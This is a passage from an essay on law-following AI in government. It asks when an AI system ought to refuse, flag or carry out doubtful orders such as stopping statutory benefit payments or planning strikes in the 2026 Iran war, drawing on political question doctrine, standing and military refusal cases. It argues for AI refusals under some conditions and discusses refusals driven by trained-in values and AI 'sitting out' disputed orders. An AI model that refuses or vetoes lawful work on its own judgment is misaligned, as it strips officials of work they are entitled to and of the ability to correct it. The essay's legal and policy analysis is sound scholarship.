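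Whether others can do the work when someone refuses depends on how the office is organized. Suppose a benefits office has 100 clerks who each handle 100 cases a week, or 10,000 in total. If five refuse an instruction in protest, they don't stop the work, because the other 95 can complete it by handling about 105 cases each.

Suppose instead that a single model handles 9,000 of the cases each week and ten clerks handle the rest. If the model refuses, each clerk faces 1,000 cases a week instead of 100. At the clerks' normal pace, the backlog would grow by 9,000 cases a week until the agency hired about 90 people or installed another model. This refusal does not legally bind anyone either, but in practice it is a veto, because the secretary cannot carry out the policy until the model is replaced.

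Suppose, for illustration, that each clerk has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a lawful instruction for an illegal one, that the clerks decide independently, and that the model has the same 5 per cent chance. On average, both offices lose 5 per cent of their work to mistaken refusals. In the staffed office, about five clerks mistakenly refuse each lawful instruction, and their colleagues can cover their work. In the automated office, the model works normally on about nineteen instructions in twenty, but on the other one, nine-tenths of the work stops. Real clerks talk to each other, so their decisions are not fully independent, but they are far from identical.

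If the instruction really is illegal, the same difference in scale is an advantage, because a model that refuses can protect the people who are owed payments and five clerks cannot. The workshop report lists "multiple independent veto points" among the tools that prevent lawless government action in advance, and presents law-following AI as a tool of the same sort. But the Constitution created the familiar veto points, such as the Senate's power to reject a treaty, while a model's refusal comes from a vendor's training. The more of an office's work a model does, and the longer it would take to replace, the clearer the illegality should be before it refuses and the faster a human should be able to review the refusal. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping a second model, or enough trained staff, in reserve.

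### First instead of last, and in thousands of copies

Courts usually have the final say. A mistaken constitutional ruling by the Supreme Court stands until the Court changes its mind or the country amends the Constitution, which is a good reason for judges to be cautious. An AI's refusal comes at the start of the process, and an official can overrule it the same afternoon if the agency has set up a way to review it. A mistaken refusal therefore does less harm, which supports giving an AI more freedom to object.

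But an AI also complies before a court can review the action. Lawfare points out that AI could let the government act too quickly for a judge to issue an injunction, leaving injured people to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government. Rozenshtein imagines a military system that detects a probe of the American electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51 and the President learns of it at breakfast, so neither has time to object. Only a legal check inside the system could have worked, and it would be far better for officials and their lawyers to settle those limits beforehand than for a model to improvise them in milliseconds.

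A judge also hears both sides in open court, where each lawyer has an incentive to point out what the other leaves out. An AI often has only the official's instructions. In the prison example, the medical staff withheld the medicine because of a forged note, and an AI pharmacist would probably have done the same. Missing facts can also make a lawful order look criminal, for instance if the official does not mention an emergency waiver. An AI with so little information may rely on crude generalisations. The workshop report describes a hypothetical system that refuses a man's request it would have granted to a woman, because it has learned that men commit more violent crime. In all these cases the AI should ask for the missing facts before it complies or refuses.

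Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for an AI that nobody can explain, used inside a classified programme that outsiders cannot see. If such a system wrongly refused a lawful order, there would be no published opinion for anyone to criticise.

Thousands of copies of one model will tend to read a statute the same way, which helps them treat people equally but makes mistakes harder to catch. Kolt expects that AI agents could make legal doctrine "increasingly centralized and brittle". O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge's ruling would change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country.

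Human bureaucracies have some protection against this because their members differ. Those differences hinder a President with a good plan as well as a would-be dictator. To show how practical limits have restrained Presidents, Rozenshtein cites Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

Disagreement among staff is also informative. If forty out of a hundred clerks object to an instruction, the secretary learns that something may be wrong. But when one model objects in 9,000 cases, it is repeating a single opinion, and the same is true when it raises no objection. Using models from several developers would help if their mistakes differed, but developers train on much of the same public text, so their models probably share some mistakes.

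### The passive virtues

Bickel thought the Supreme Court could strike a law down, uphold it or decline to decide. It could decline by turning away an appeal, finding that the plaintiff had no right to sue, treating the case as premature or calling the question political. In *The Least Dangerous Branch*, he called these techniques the "passive virtues" because the Court could use them to let an act stand without approving it.

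One of his examples was Naim v. Naim. In 1955 and 1956, soon after ordering schools to desegregate, the Court twice avoided ruling on Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. It struck the ban down in Loving v. Virginia (1967), and at least it had not upheld the ban in the meantime. But because the Court did not rule in Naim, Virginia's annulment of the couple's marriage stood.

A court that declines to decide leaves in place whatever somebody has already done. Usually the government has acted and a private person is complaining, so dismissal favours the government. If the government were the one suing, dismissal would work against it. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, considers using the political question doctrine to stop the United States from bringing certain constitutional challenges to state regulations of commerce. Dismissing such a challenge would leave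 the state's regulation in force.

An AI is in a different position from a court because it is involved before the official's plan is carried out. If it does nothing, the plan does not go ahead, which has the effect of an injunction. If it carries out the order without comment, the plan goes ahead just as it would if a court dismissed a challenge to it. But the AI has then done the work, whereas a judge who dismisses a challenge to a war does not plan the air strikes. Order (b) is harder still if the AI runs the payment system, because on payday it must either pay or not pay, and either choice favours somebody.

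O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in 2025, that comes close to Bickel's third option. In truly ambiguous constitutional crises, military AI systems could obey their best interpretation of the law, or they could "simply default to sitting them out" and leave the matter to human soldiers. Sitting out is neutral only if the human soldiers can manage without the AI. If a model sat out a disputed order in the office with 100 clerks, people would still decide the outcome, but in the office with ten clerks, the model's absence would decide it. Sitting out also helps whichever side in a constitutional crisis depends less on the AI. An agency that wants its AI to be able to stay neutral has to keep enough people who can do the work.

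The other half of Bickel's idea, declining to approve, is easier for an AI to follow. Bickel feared that a bad law would borrow a court's prestige. An official could similarly borrow an AI's prestige by claiming that the system had processed an order and found no legal problem, when it had never checked. A government AI's records should therefore distinguish "carried out, legality not assessed" from "assessed and found lawful".

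## Orders that are illegal but that no court will review

When a court dismisses a case as non-justiciable, it leaves open whether the official acted lawfully. The doctrine changes the result only when the challenger would otherwise have won, because if the official had acted lawfully, the judge could have said so and ruled for the government. Fallon's *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum* quotes the legal scholar Louis Michael Seidman making this point, that the doctrine matters only where an official has violated a right and the court leaves it unenforced. An AI that treats "no court will hear this" as "this is allowed" would therefore be wrong in the cases where the doctrine changes the result.

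### Rules that courts do not fully enforce

In a 1978 Harvard Law Review article, *Fair Measure*, the constitutional scholar Lawrence Sager described what he called underenforced norms, constitutional rules that bind officials further than courts will enforce them. Equal protection is an example. Judges uphold almost any distinction in a tax law if they can imagine a rational purpose for it. They defer because they are badly placed to redesign a tax code, not because the Constitution permits arbitrary taxes. On Sager's view, a legislator who votes for a tax break that she knows has no purpose except to reward her friends violates the Constitution, even though a court would uphold the law.

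Since Nixon v. United States, a senator in an impeachment trial can be fairly sure that no court will review the Senate's procedure, but she still has to work out what the word "try" requires of her. Not everyone would call such a requirement law. In an 1897 lecture, Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do, and on that definition a rule that no court will apply is at most a moral or political claim. His definition doesn't help the senator decide what "try" requires.

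She also has to do so under oath. Article VI of the Constitution requires federal and state legislators, judges and executive officers to swear or affirm that they will support it. The oath has no exception for questions that judges decline to answer. It arguably matters most on those questions, because on other questions a court can force an official to obey a ruling whether or not she has sworn an oath.

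Officers who use an AI have sworn to support the Constitution, and they cannot keep that oath if those who assist them hide legal problems from them. An AI takes no oath itself, but the officers' oath gives it a good reason to report its doubts about an order, even when no court will hear the case. This is a weaker reason for the AI to refuse the order, because the oath leaves the officer to judge what the Constitution requires.

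Fallon, a Harvard law professor, examined the limits of the doctrine. When the Supreme Court calls a question political, it accepts that a court would exceed its legal power, or act *ultra vires*, by answering it. But the branch that does hold the power can exceed it too. The Senate may decide what counts as an impeachment trial, for example, but it may not sentence a convicted official to hard labour, because the Constitution limits the punishment to removal and disqualification from office. Fallon thinks a court could intervene if the Senate did so. His clearest precedent is Coyle v. Smith (1911), in which the Court struck down a federal law that stopped Oklahoma from moving its state capital, although Congress's decisions under the Guarantee Clause are normally final.

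This produces what Fallon calls the ultra vires conundrum. To stop another branch from exceeding its powers, a court has to decide where those powers end, and if it decides wrongly, it exceeds its own powers. No higher body exists to settle the dispute. Fallon leaves the final judgment to officials of the other branches and, in the end, to citizens, and an AI is neither an official nor a citizen.

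Fallon's account helps with a question Sager's leaves open, whether anyone else's answer counts when the courts won't rule. Sometimes it does, as with impeachment trials. The Constitution lets the Senate decide how to conduct them, so an AI assisting the Senate should accept its decision to have a committee hear the witnesses. But Fallon finds it implausible that the Constitution leaves state legislatures to judge their own electoral maps, so a gerrymandered map may violate the Constitution even though the legislature approved it and no federal court will strike it down.

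### The Vietnam cases

Congress never declared war on North Vietnam. It passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in August 1964, and the fighting later spread far beyond what that resolution authorised, according to Georgetown law professor Vladeck in *215. The Supreme Court and Vietnam*.

In 1970 Massachusetts sued Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird directly in the Supreme Court, asking it to decide whether the federal government could make the state's citizens fight abroad in a war that Congress had not declared. The Court refused to hear Massachusetts v. Laird and gave no reason. Justice William O. Douglas dissented from that refusal, though he did not call the war illegal. He wrote that the state was asking "whether under our Constitution presidential wars are permissible", and that if they were not, the Court would have to determine whether Congress had in effect declared this one. Root (2026),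 in *Will SCOTUS Review the Iran War's Constitutionality?*, quotes his conclusion that the state's question was justiciable.

Dozens of other challenges failed, including some by soldiers with orders to deploy. Federal appeals courts eventually held that most of these disputes were not justiciable, either because the wrong people had sued or because the claims raised political questions. Four justices dissented at various times from the Supreme Court's refusals to hear the appeals, but no single appeal got the four votes the Court requires. In August 1973 Justice Douglas, acting alone, reinstated a trial judge's order against the bombing of Cambodia, and his colleagues overruled him the same day. The war ended without the Supreme Court ruling on whether it was legal.

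That silence is poor evidence that it was. The historian Michal Belknap, whom Root quotes, thinks the Court avoided a conflict with the executive to protect its institutional interests. The Court was not following an old practice either, since Vladeck lists earlier wartime disputes that judges did decide, including captures at sea during the undeclared war with France at the end of the 1790s and Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports. He adds that people have since taken the Vietnam refusals as an endorsement of leaving such questions to Congress and the President. If so, courts are now reluctant to review wars partly because of orders that gave no reasons.

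### When nobody may sue

Standing, the rule on who may bring a case, stops courts from ruling more often than the political question doctrine does. Plaintiffs must show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In July 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed a suit by taxpayers who claimed that American military aid to Israel violated the Constitution and international treaties. They said that the aid distressed them and made them complicit in genocide, but the judge held that this did not give them standing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Challenging Military Aid to Israel Thrown Out* (2026) reproduces the ruling. The post supports the result on the ground that opponents of the aid can turn to the political process.

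In 2026 the Supreme Court applied the rule to President Trump's new White House ballroom. It held that the National Trust for Historic Preservation, a private organisation that protects old buildings, had no standing to challenge the project, so construction could continue. In the WYSO interview *Law professor discusses SCOTUS' recent approach on who can sue the president*, Vladeck predicted that the ruling would leave hardly anyone able to challenge how the President rebuilds the White House. He also criticised the justices for applying the rule inconsistently and, it appears, more strictly when the President is a Republican.

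A dismissal for lack of standing is even weaker evidence of legality than a political question ruling, because the judge examines the plaintiff's right to sue rather than the act. An illegal act that harms everybody slightly may harm nobody enough to give them standing, so a widespread breach can escape review. In order (b), the families who lose their payments could sue. If the secretary instead spent money on a programme that Congress had refused to fund, perhaps nobody would have standing. An AI that processed the transfer could still notice that the statute forbids it.

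### Order (c) and the war with Iran

Order (c), to plan strikes in a war that Congress has not authorised, has had a real counterpart since 28 February 2026, when American forces joined Israel in large-scale strikes on Iran. The main statute, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, requires a President who begins military action without congressional approval to notify Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress extends the deadline (CBS News, *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, 2026).

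Suppose a commander gives a planning AI the same order several times that year. Its wording stays the same, but the legal problem changes.

In the first days of March no deadline has passed, so the only question for the AI is whether the Constitution allowed the President to start this war alone. The Supreme Court has long accepted that a President may repel a sudden attack, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran would have hit American forces once Israel struck. But officials declined to substantiate any imminent threat, according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. A staff AI may not have seen the intelligence that would settle the matter.

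By 1 May the problem was narrower, because 60 days had passed since the administration notified Congress on 2 March. Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Lawfare (2026) points out that Trump appears to concede in this letter that the clock had started. Meanwhile, the navy was still blockading Iranian ports and had turned back 45 commercial ships. The Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war in the Prize Cases during the Civil War. Just Security rejects the administration's argument, though it admits that the legal theory behind it has precedents. Whether a blockade counts as "hostilities" depends on the meaning of a statute, and the Court was willing to answer that sort of question in Zivotofsky. A planning AI might read the relevant facts every morning in the navy's logs.

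Trump also told reporters on 1 May that every other President had considered the War Powers Resolution "totally unconstitutional", as NewsGhana's *Trump Tells Congress Iran Hostilities Are Over, Sidestepping War Powers Deadline* (2026) reports. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose the 60-day limit, according to *Trump Must Justify Iran War to Congress Now*, from the watchdog group POGO. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* notes that the formal letter claimed to have satisfied the statute and did not call it unconstitutional.

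An AI instructed to accept the President's legal opinions would therefore have two conflicting ones, one implying that the limit applies and the other that it is void. It should ask for the written opinion before relying on a remark to reporters, though the written opinion may be hard to get. In June, the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026) said the claim that hostilities had ended was false and asked the administration to publish the legal opinion behind it. Even a convincing argument against the statute would not fully settle the question, because the Constitution would still give Congress the power to declare war.

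The House voted 215 to 208 on 3 June to direct the President to end the hostilities, and the Senate agreed by 50 to 48 on 23 June. No such measure had passed both chambers before. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature. The 1973 statute requires the President to withdraw forces if Congress directs it in this way, and the resolution's sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, called it binding in East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026). The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The administration's best support is INS v. Chadha, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give a measure legal effect without presenting it to the President. That case was about a deportation, and no court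 has applied it to a war.

A second measure, which would have gone to the President, failed in the Senate the next day, after Trump confronted Republican senators over lunch. An AI reading the record on 25 June would therefore have found that both chambers wanted the war to end but had not passed a law to end it. The June vote still matters because, under Justice Robert Jackson's reasoning in the Steel Seizure case, a President's claim to power is weakest when he defies the expressed will of Congress.

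Fighting resumed in July. On 10 July the administration notified Congress of what it treated as new hostilities, although POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* argues that the earlier ones had never ended. Even on the administration's count, 60 days from that notice ran out on 8 September. The Senate then rejected two further resolutions from the House, by 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 in November. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that administrations of both parties have considered this way of ending a war unconstitutional, so an AI cannot treat the objection as unique to one President.

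No court has decided who is right. On 24 September an Iranian-American advocacy group, NIAC Action, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* describes standing and the political question doctrine as likely to be serious obstacles, as they were in suits over Kosovo and Libya. The group first relied on harm to its members' relatives in Iran. In November eight Iranian civilians who had lost family members joined the suit, including the father of a girl killed in the bombing of her school in Minab. His injury is concrete, but the government may still argue that foreigners abroad cannot bring this claim. In December the plaintiffs asked for a judgment without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault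 Unconstitutional*, and the court had not yet ruled.

### What an AI should do when courts stay silent

The simplest policy is for the AI not to refuse an order as illegal when the courts will not rule on its legality. If judges will not decide whether the war is legal, the AI gives its view and still plans the strikes. The best argument for this policy is that a private company's model should not pre-empt the democratic process. Judges leave such disputes to people whom voters can remove, and voters removed many of them in November 2026. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Senate Democrats, about to take the majority, were already considering using war funding to stop the fighting.

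But this policy requires more obedience than any court has. A judge who dismisses a case does not tell officers that they must carry out the order. If Congress ended the war by statute, over the President's veto, and the courts then found that nobody had standing to enforce the statute, the AI would keep planning strikes that plainly violated it. The AI's behaviour would also depend on procedural matters such as who can sue. Vladeck expects that a chamber of Congress could sue from January 2027 without most of the usual standing problems. If one did, the AI might be able to refuse an order in January that it had to obey in December, even though the law about war had not changed.

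Sager's argument suggests the opposite policy, under which the AI follows the law whether or not a court would enforce it. Congress's power over war would then have some effect even when no judge protects it. But the AI would have to decide for itself whether a blockade counts as hostilities, whether Chadha defeats the June resolution and whether Iran was about to attack. Suppose it concluded in July that the war was illegal and refused all further planning. American bases in the region were under Iranian fire that month, and if the staff depended on the AI, troops could have died because of its reading of a disputed statute. In November it would also have imposed a halt that the Senate had just declined to order. The Senate's vote did not authorise the war, but it is a strong reason for an AI to hesitate before ending it.

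A middle option is for the AI to flag the order, reporting and recording its doubt while continuing to plan. The officer then knows what the oath puts at stake, the vendor does not gain control of the army, and the evidence survives until a court or a committee of Congress can use it. At worst, the AI helps to fight an illegal war, and its report does nothing to protect the people being bombed. The report may not do much inside the government either, because the lawyers who would receive it work for the President and may already have approved the war in an opinion that nobody outside has seen. For flagging to be very useful, Congress would have to create a channel to its own committees or an independent inspector, so that the AI does not have to choose between silence and leaking.

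Flagging is still the most defensible response to order (c) as it stood for most of 2026, because the law was contested and the AI might have lacked important facts, not because no court had ruled. If Congress had ended the war by a valid statute and a commander had then ordered new offensive strikes, the AI would have had much the same ground for refusing as in order (b), whether or not anyone could sue. Equally, the answer to a legal question may be too uncertain to justify an AI's refusal even if any court would hear the case.

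## Soldiers who refused orders

Military law offers the closest precedent for an AI that refuses an order, because military courts have applied the political question doctrine to soldiers who refused orders and then challenged their legality. Most of those soldiers lost, and their cases show which legal objections a court will hear from a subordinate and how clearly illegal an order has to be.

### The medic and the blue cap

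In August 1995 the Army told Specialist Michael New's battalion, based in Germany, that it would join a United Nations peacekeeping force in Macedonia. The soldiers were to add a UN shoulder patch and a blue UN cap to their uniforms. New, a medic, feared that wearing them would signal that he had shifted his allegiance from the United States to the UN. His superiors had him research the UN's history, and he wrote back that he did not "understand the legal basis" of the order. Sergeants and commanders tried to reassure him. On 10 October he reported in uniform without the patch or cap, and when his battalion commander gave him a second chance two hours later, he refused again.

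A court-martial convicted New of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. On appeal, he argued mainly that the insignia violated the Army's uniform regulation, which bars foreign badges, and that the deployment was illegal because President Bill Clinton had misdescribed the mission to Congress and had not complied with the statute on American participation in UN operations.

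In *United States v. New*, Chief Judge Crawford (2001), writing for the highest military court, reviewed the legality of the uniform order but not that of the deployment. She found the order lawful because it related to a military duty and New had not shown that it broke the regulation. The regulation lets commanders prescribe dress in a manoeuvre area and require extra items for safety, and the trial judge had found that recognisable insignia would help protect the troops. Crawford then quoted Brennan's six tests and held that the deployment's legality was a political question, and the court upheld New's discharge.

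The court therefore ruled on New's objection to the cap but not on his objection to the Macedonia deployment. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge who finds a question political dismisses the plaintiff's claim. In a court-martial the government brings the case, so the same holding removed part of New's defence and helped to convict him.

Judge Andrew Effron joined Crawford's opinion but also wrote separately to limit this use of the doctrine to legal principles that divide power between Congress and the President. He said a military judge must still rule on an order that requires a soldier to commit a crime or violates the soldier's own rights, even if the subject is politically sensitive.

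New then went to the civilian courts. In *United States ex rel. New v. Rumsfeld*, Williams (2006) upheld the result for a federal appeals court but admitted that this use of the doctrine "might be highly contestable in another context". Civilian judges had already decided claims under two of the constitutional provisions New relied on. But Williams thought a broader doctrine was justified because New had used what the military courts call the "self-help remedy of disobedience". Brennan's worries about reopening settled decisions and officials contradicting each other are especially serious when a soldier acts on his own view of the law. An AI's refusal is also self-help, so some questions that a judge could answer in a lawsuit may still be poor grounds for an AI to refuse.

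### Who has to prove what

Military courts presume that an order is lawful until the person who disobeyed it shows otherwise. New complained that the government had offered no evidence that the UN cap had anything to do with safety. Williams replied that New had offered no evidence that it didn't, so the presumption decided the point.

The presumption doesn't protect an order that is illegal on its face, such as an order to commit a crime. But a soldier's belief that an order is plainly illegal is not enough to overcome it. William Winthrop, a nineteenth-century Army lawyer whose treatise the judges in New still argued over, reasoned that the superior often knows facts and reasons that the subordinate does not. An order to seize a citizen's property may be unlawful in peacetime and lawful in war. Winthrop thought disobedience was justified only in an "extreme" case, with clear and convincing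 evidence of illegality.

Courts have not settled exactly how heavy the burden is. Effron asked whether the accused must prove that the order was illegal or only raise the issue so that a judge can examine it afresh. The second version would suit an AI better, because an AI that can cite a specific statute gives a reviewer something to check, even if it cannot prove its case with the information available in one office.

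The judges in New also disagreed about who should decide whether an order is lawful. Crawford gave that question to the military judge rather than the panel of officers and soldiers that serves as a jury, because different panels might reach opposite conclusions about the same order and nobody can appeal an acquittal. Judge Eugene Sullivan objected that this took a central part of the defence away from the panel, and he quoted an earlier judge's remark that American service members are "neither puppets nor robots". Crawford's worry about inconsistency is more useful for government AI. If models from different vendors interpret the same order differently, the agencies using them will need one reviewer whose answer applies to all of them.

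### Manifest illegality

Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army Reserve doctor, left her unit at the end of December 1990 as it prepared to deploy for the Gulf War. She believed that American forces would destroy Iraq's water and power plants and that thousands of civilians would die as a result. She spent the next month campaigning against the war, then turned herself in. A court-martial convicted her of desertion, and she was confined for 240 days.

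Judge Gierke held in 1995 that the legality of the war was a political question and that the trial judge had been right to exclude evidence about it. He also stated the threshold of manifest illegality, under which a soldier has a duty to disobey an order only when it requires "a positive act that constitutes a crime" and is "so manifestly beyond the legal power or discretion of the commander" that no rational doubt remains. He took these words from the appeal of William Calley, the lieutenant convicted of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Huet-Vaughn had no evidence that anyone had ordered her personally to commit a war crime.

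A soldier must refuse an order that reaches this threshold. Below it, soldiers mostly refuse at their own risk. If an order is illegal but not obviously so, a soldier who refuses it has a defence if the judge later agrees that it was illegal, and a soldier who obeys it is usually safe as well. Lawfare quotes the rule that acting on orders is a defence unless the accused knew that they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. But a soldier who refuses a lawful order has no defence, even if they sincerely believed it was illegal.

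### Conscience, and asking a court first

Captain Dale Noyd had served in the Air Force for more than a decade, including time teaching psychology and leadership, when he refused to train a student pilot in the F-100, a fighter used in Vietnam. He thought the Vietnam War was unjust, though he did not oppose all wars. The Air Force had turned down his requests to leave or to be reassigned. A court-martial sentenced him to dismissal and a year's confinement at hard labour.

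Chief Judge Quinn upheld the conviction in 1969. He accepted that Noyd was sincere but called a right of private judgment over orders "unthinkable and unworkable". His best example was a soldier who opposed desegregation. If Noyd could refuse to support a war he thought unjust, that soldier could refuse to help enforce a court order admitting Black children to a public school. Quinn also noticed that Noyd had found it consistent with his conscience to teach people who were likely to fight in Vietnam and to complete his own training on the F-100.

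Noyd's case supports the ban on refusing for policy reasons. An AI that refused lawful orders because of values it acquired in training would also be exercising private judgment, and the public could not predict which orders it would refuse. But Quinn also examined whether the Secretary of the Air Force had legally denied Noyd's request, because an illegal denial would have made the flying order illegal too. An AI that receives a routine instruction may likewise need to check whether the decision behind the instruction was legal.

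Captain Nathan Smith tried to avoid disobeying orders. He served at the Kuwait headquarters of the campaign against the Islamic State, a group he called an "army of butchers", according to Courthouse News. He considered the campaign a "good war", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Smith v. Obama* (2016), but he asked the court to declare it illegal because it had run past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution.

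Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Smith v. Obama* explains that Smith lacked standing because the President, not a captain following orders, would have been responsible for any violation of the statute. Courts had let some soldiers sue during the Vietnam War, but Smith did not claim that his deployment was involuntary or put him at risk of serious injury. The judge also held that the case raised a political question. One commentator for Just Security accepts the ruling on standing but thinks the political question ruling was wrong. The criticism has merit, since Smith's claim rested on a statute and the Supreme Court had said in *Zivotofsky* that judges ordinarily decide such claims. Smith's appeal also ended without a ruling on the legality of the war.

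The holding on standing matters more for AI. If the President alone breaks the law by fighting without authority, a staff officer who plans operations does not break an oath by obeying. That weakens the argument that a planning AI must refuse order (c) to avoid breaking the law itself.

Neither New, who refused orders, nor Smith, who sued instead, could get a ruling on his deployment. Effron pointed out that soldiers have other outlets. They can file a formal complaint against a commander, go to an inspector general or write to members of Congress, and a statute protects them from reprisals for doing so. An AI has such outlets only if people set them up for it.

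### The 2025 video and the easy case

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling troops and intelligence officers that they can and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour punishable by death. Yet Pam Bondi, his attorney general at the time, had earlier filed a brief stating that military officers must not carry out unlawful orders. She filed it in support of Trump in Trump v. United States (2024), the case about whether prosecutors can charge a former President over official acts.

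The lawmakers and Bondi were right about the rule, but "refuse illegal orders" leaves out the presumption that orders are lawful, the threshold for refusing one, and the penalty for guessing wrong. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* (2025) warns troops more fully that they risk punishment both for disobeying a lawful order and for obeying an unlawful one. The project puts them in touch with experienced lawyers. An AI also needs someone to ask, preferably before it receives a doubtful order at short notice.

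Some orders are so clearly unlawful that soldiers can recognize them as such without legal advice. In her dissent in Trump v. United States, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a President ordering the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. She argued that the majority's ruling would make the President immune from prosecution for it. The troops would still have a duty to refuse, because the killing would plainly be murder and no undisclosed waiver or emergency could make it lawful. A military judge could not avoid ruling on the order's legality by calling it a political question.

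O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan then imagine a Seal Team Six of AI henchmen, which might carry out the order. Any government AI with access to weapons should refuse it outright. A test that uses only this example would be too easy, because a President who wanted a rival dead would be unlikely to say so. The AI might instead receive coordinates and a file describing the target as a terrorist. It should at least delay carrying out an unexplained order to kill somebody inside the United States until a person with the authority to check confirms who the target is.

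### The benefit payments and the war

Applied literally, Gierke's threshold would not require an AI to refuse order (b), the instruction to stop payments that a statute says the department "shall" make, because withholding a benefit is unlawful but usually not a crime. Winthrop's test for when a soldier may refuse is more helpful because it covers an order "clearly repugnant to some specific statute". An AI could refuse on that basis if the statute had no exception that might apply. If the department's lawyers pointed to a plausible exception, the illegality would no longer be manifest, and the AI should flag the order rather than refuse it.

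Under the Army's 1917 manual, which Effron quotes, it also mattered whether anyone could repair the harm later. A department can make up a missed payment, but a family that has lost its home in the meantime may not get it back. The AI should therefore press for a quick answer rather than just log its doubt.

The military threshold is also too strict for order (b). The Follow the Rules Act protects civil servants who refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would not be a crime. An AI in a benefits office does a civil servant's work, so the Act is the better model.

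Order (c) is different because planning the strikes involves choosing targets. Under New and Huet-Vaughn, a soldier could not refuse to plan the strikes merely because Congress had not authorised the war. But if a commander told the AI to strike a hospital in order to kill its patients, the AI would have received a personal order to commit a war crime, which Huet-Vaughn never did. The AI should refuse that instruction and could continue with the rest of the plan. A power station that supplies both an army base and a city is a harder case. The AI should flag it, because the legality of the strike may depend on military facts and on the expected harm to civilians.

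The precedents are too restrictive in one respect. If Congress ended the war by a valid statute and a soldier then refused to take part in new strikes, a court-martial that followed New might still treat the matter as a political question. No court appears to have faced that case. An AI's designers need not copy the result, because the reasons Williams gave for a broader doctrine concern military discipline and have no bearing on what the statute means.

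### Refusing without a court-martial

Winthrop wrote that a soldier who disobeys does so "on his own personal responsibility and at his own risk". Most people will not risk a criminal conviction over a doubtful reading of a regulation, so military law can let soldiers refuse without saying exactly how sure they must be. An AI does not face that risk, so its developer and the agency have to decide in advance how sure it must be before it refuses.

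Whether an AI should refuse an order depends on how likely the order is to be illegal and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the order is illegal, *R* the harm done by refusing a lawful order and *C* the harm done by carrying out an illegal one. Refusing does less expected harm when *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *C*). If a mistaken refusal is nine times as harmful as mistaken compliance, the AI should refuse only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the order is illegal. If mistaken compliance is nine times as harmful as a mistaken refusal, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

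On this reasoning, the threshold should depend on the order. A high threshold suits an order whose delay could get troops killed, but not an order to destroy the only copy of an archive. The formula relies on a model's estimate of *p*, which may be badly wrong. Officials should set *R* and *C* for each kind of task, because deciding how much harm a refusal does is a policy choice. Where the threshold is low, the AI should usually hold the order and ask, because a short pause does less harm than a refusal.

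New's refusal also led to rulings by a trial judge, two military appeals courts and then the civilian courts over about a decade, and later soldiers could read their reasons. If an AI refuses an order, the agency may retrain it or switch vendors without anyone learning whether the refusal was correct. Anyone reviewing the refusal would also need some law to apply. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that existing law imposes duties on persons, so strictly speaking, an AI cannot break it. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without necessarily having rights.

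### How much illegality gets through

The obvious objection to the manifest illegality threshold is that it lets most illegality through. Officials rarely give orders as blatantly illegal as the one to Seal Team Six, and a lawyer's memo can make almost anything look arguably legal. Some violations never appear in any single order. In O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's example, AI agents at the tax agency pick the President's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so, and each audit would look lawful.

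People in a chain of command also get used to carrying out orders without judging them. New's lawyers tried to remove Colonel Dana Kwist from the court-martial panel because he had sent a captain to Macedonia. Kwist said that he had never formed an opinion about the blue beret and that "I fill squares based on the taskings." An AI that watched only for manifest crimes could likewise process thousands of doubtful orders without forming an opinion about them.

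Winthrop wrote that a court would hold the superior alone responsible for the harm. That is less reassuring after Trump v. United States if the superior is the President. Winthrop also thought it wiser for a soldier to obey an arbitrary order "even to his own detriment" and seek redress later, but the detriment from order (b) falls on the families.

Effron replies that armed forces cannot work if each soldier settles constitutional disputes. He asked what would have happened in Korea, an undeclared and bitterly disputed war, if courts-martial had been free to excuse men who thought the war illegal. American officers give their advice and then carry out whatever policy civilians choose. Fissell, in *Boundaries*, adds that this matters at senior levels because nearly every decision there involves trade-offs that only civilian leaders can legitimately make. An officer who disliked a war could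 easily find a doubtful legal objection to it, and so could a model whose training had biased it against war. A high threshold for refusal makes it harder to pass off a policy objection as a legal one.

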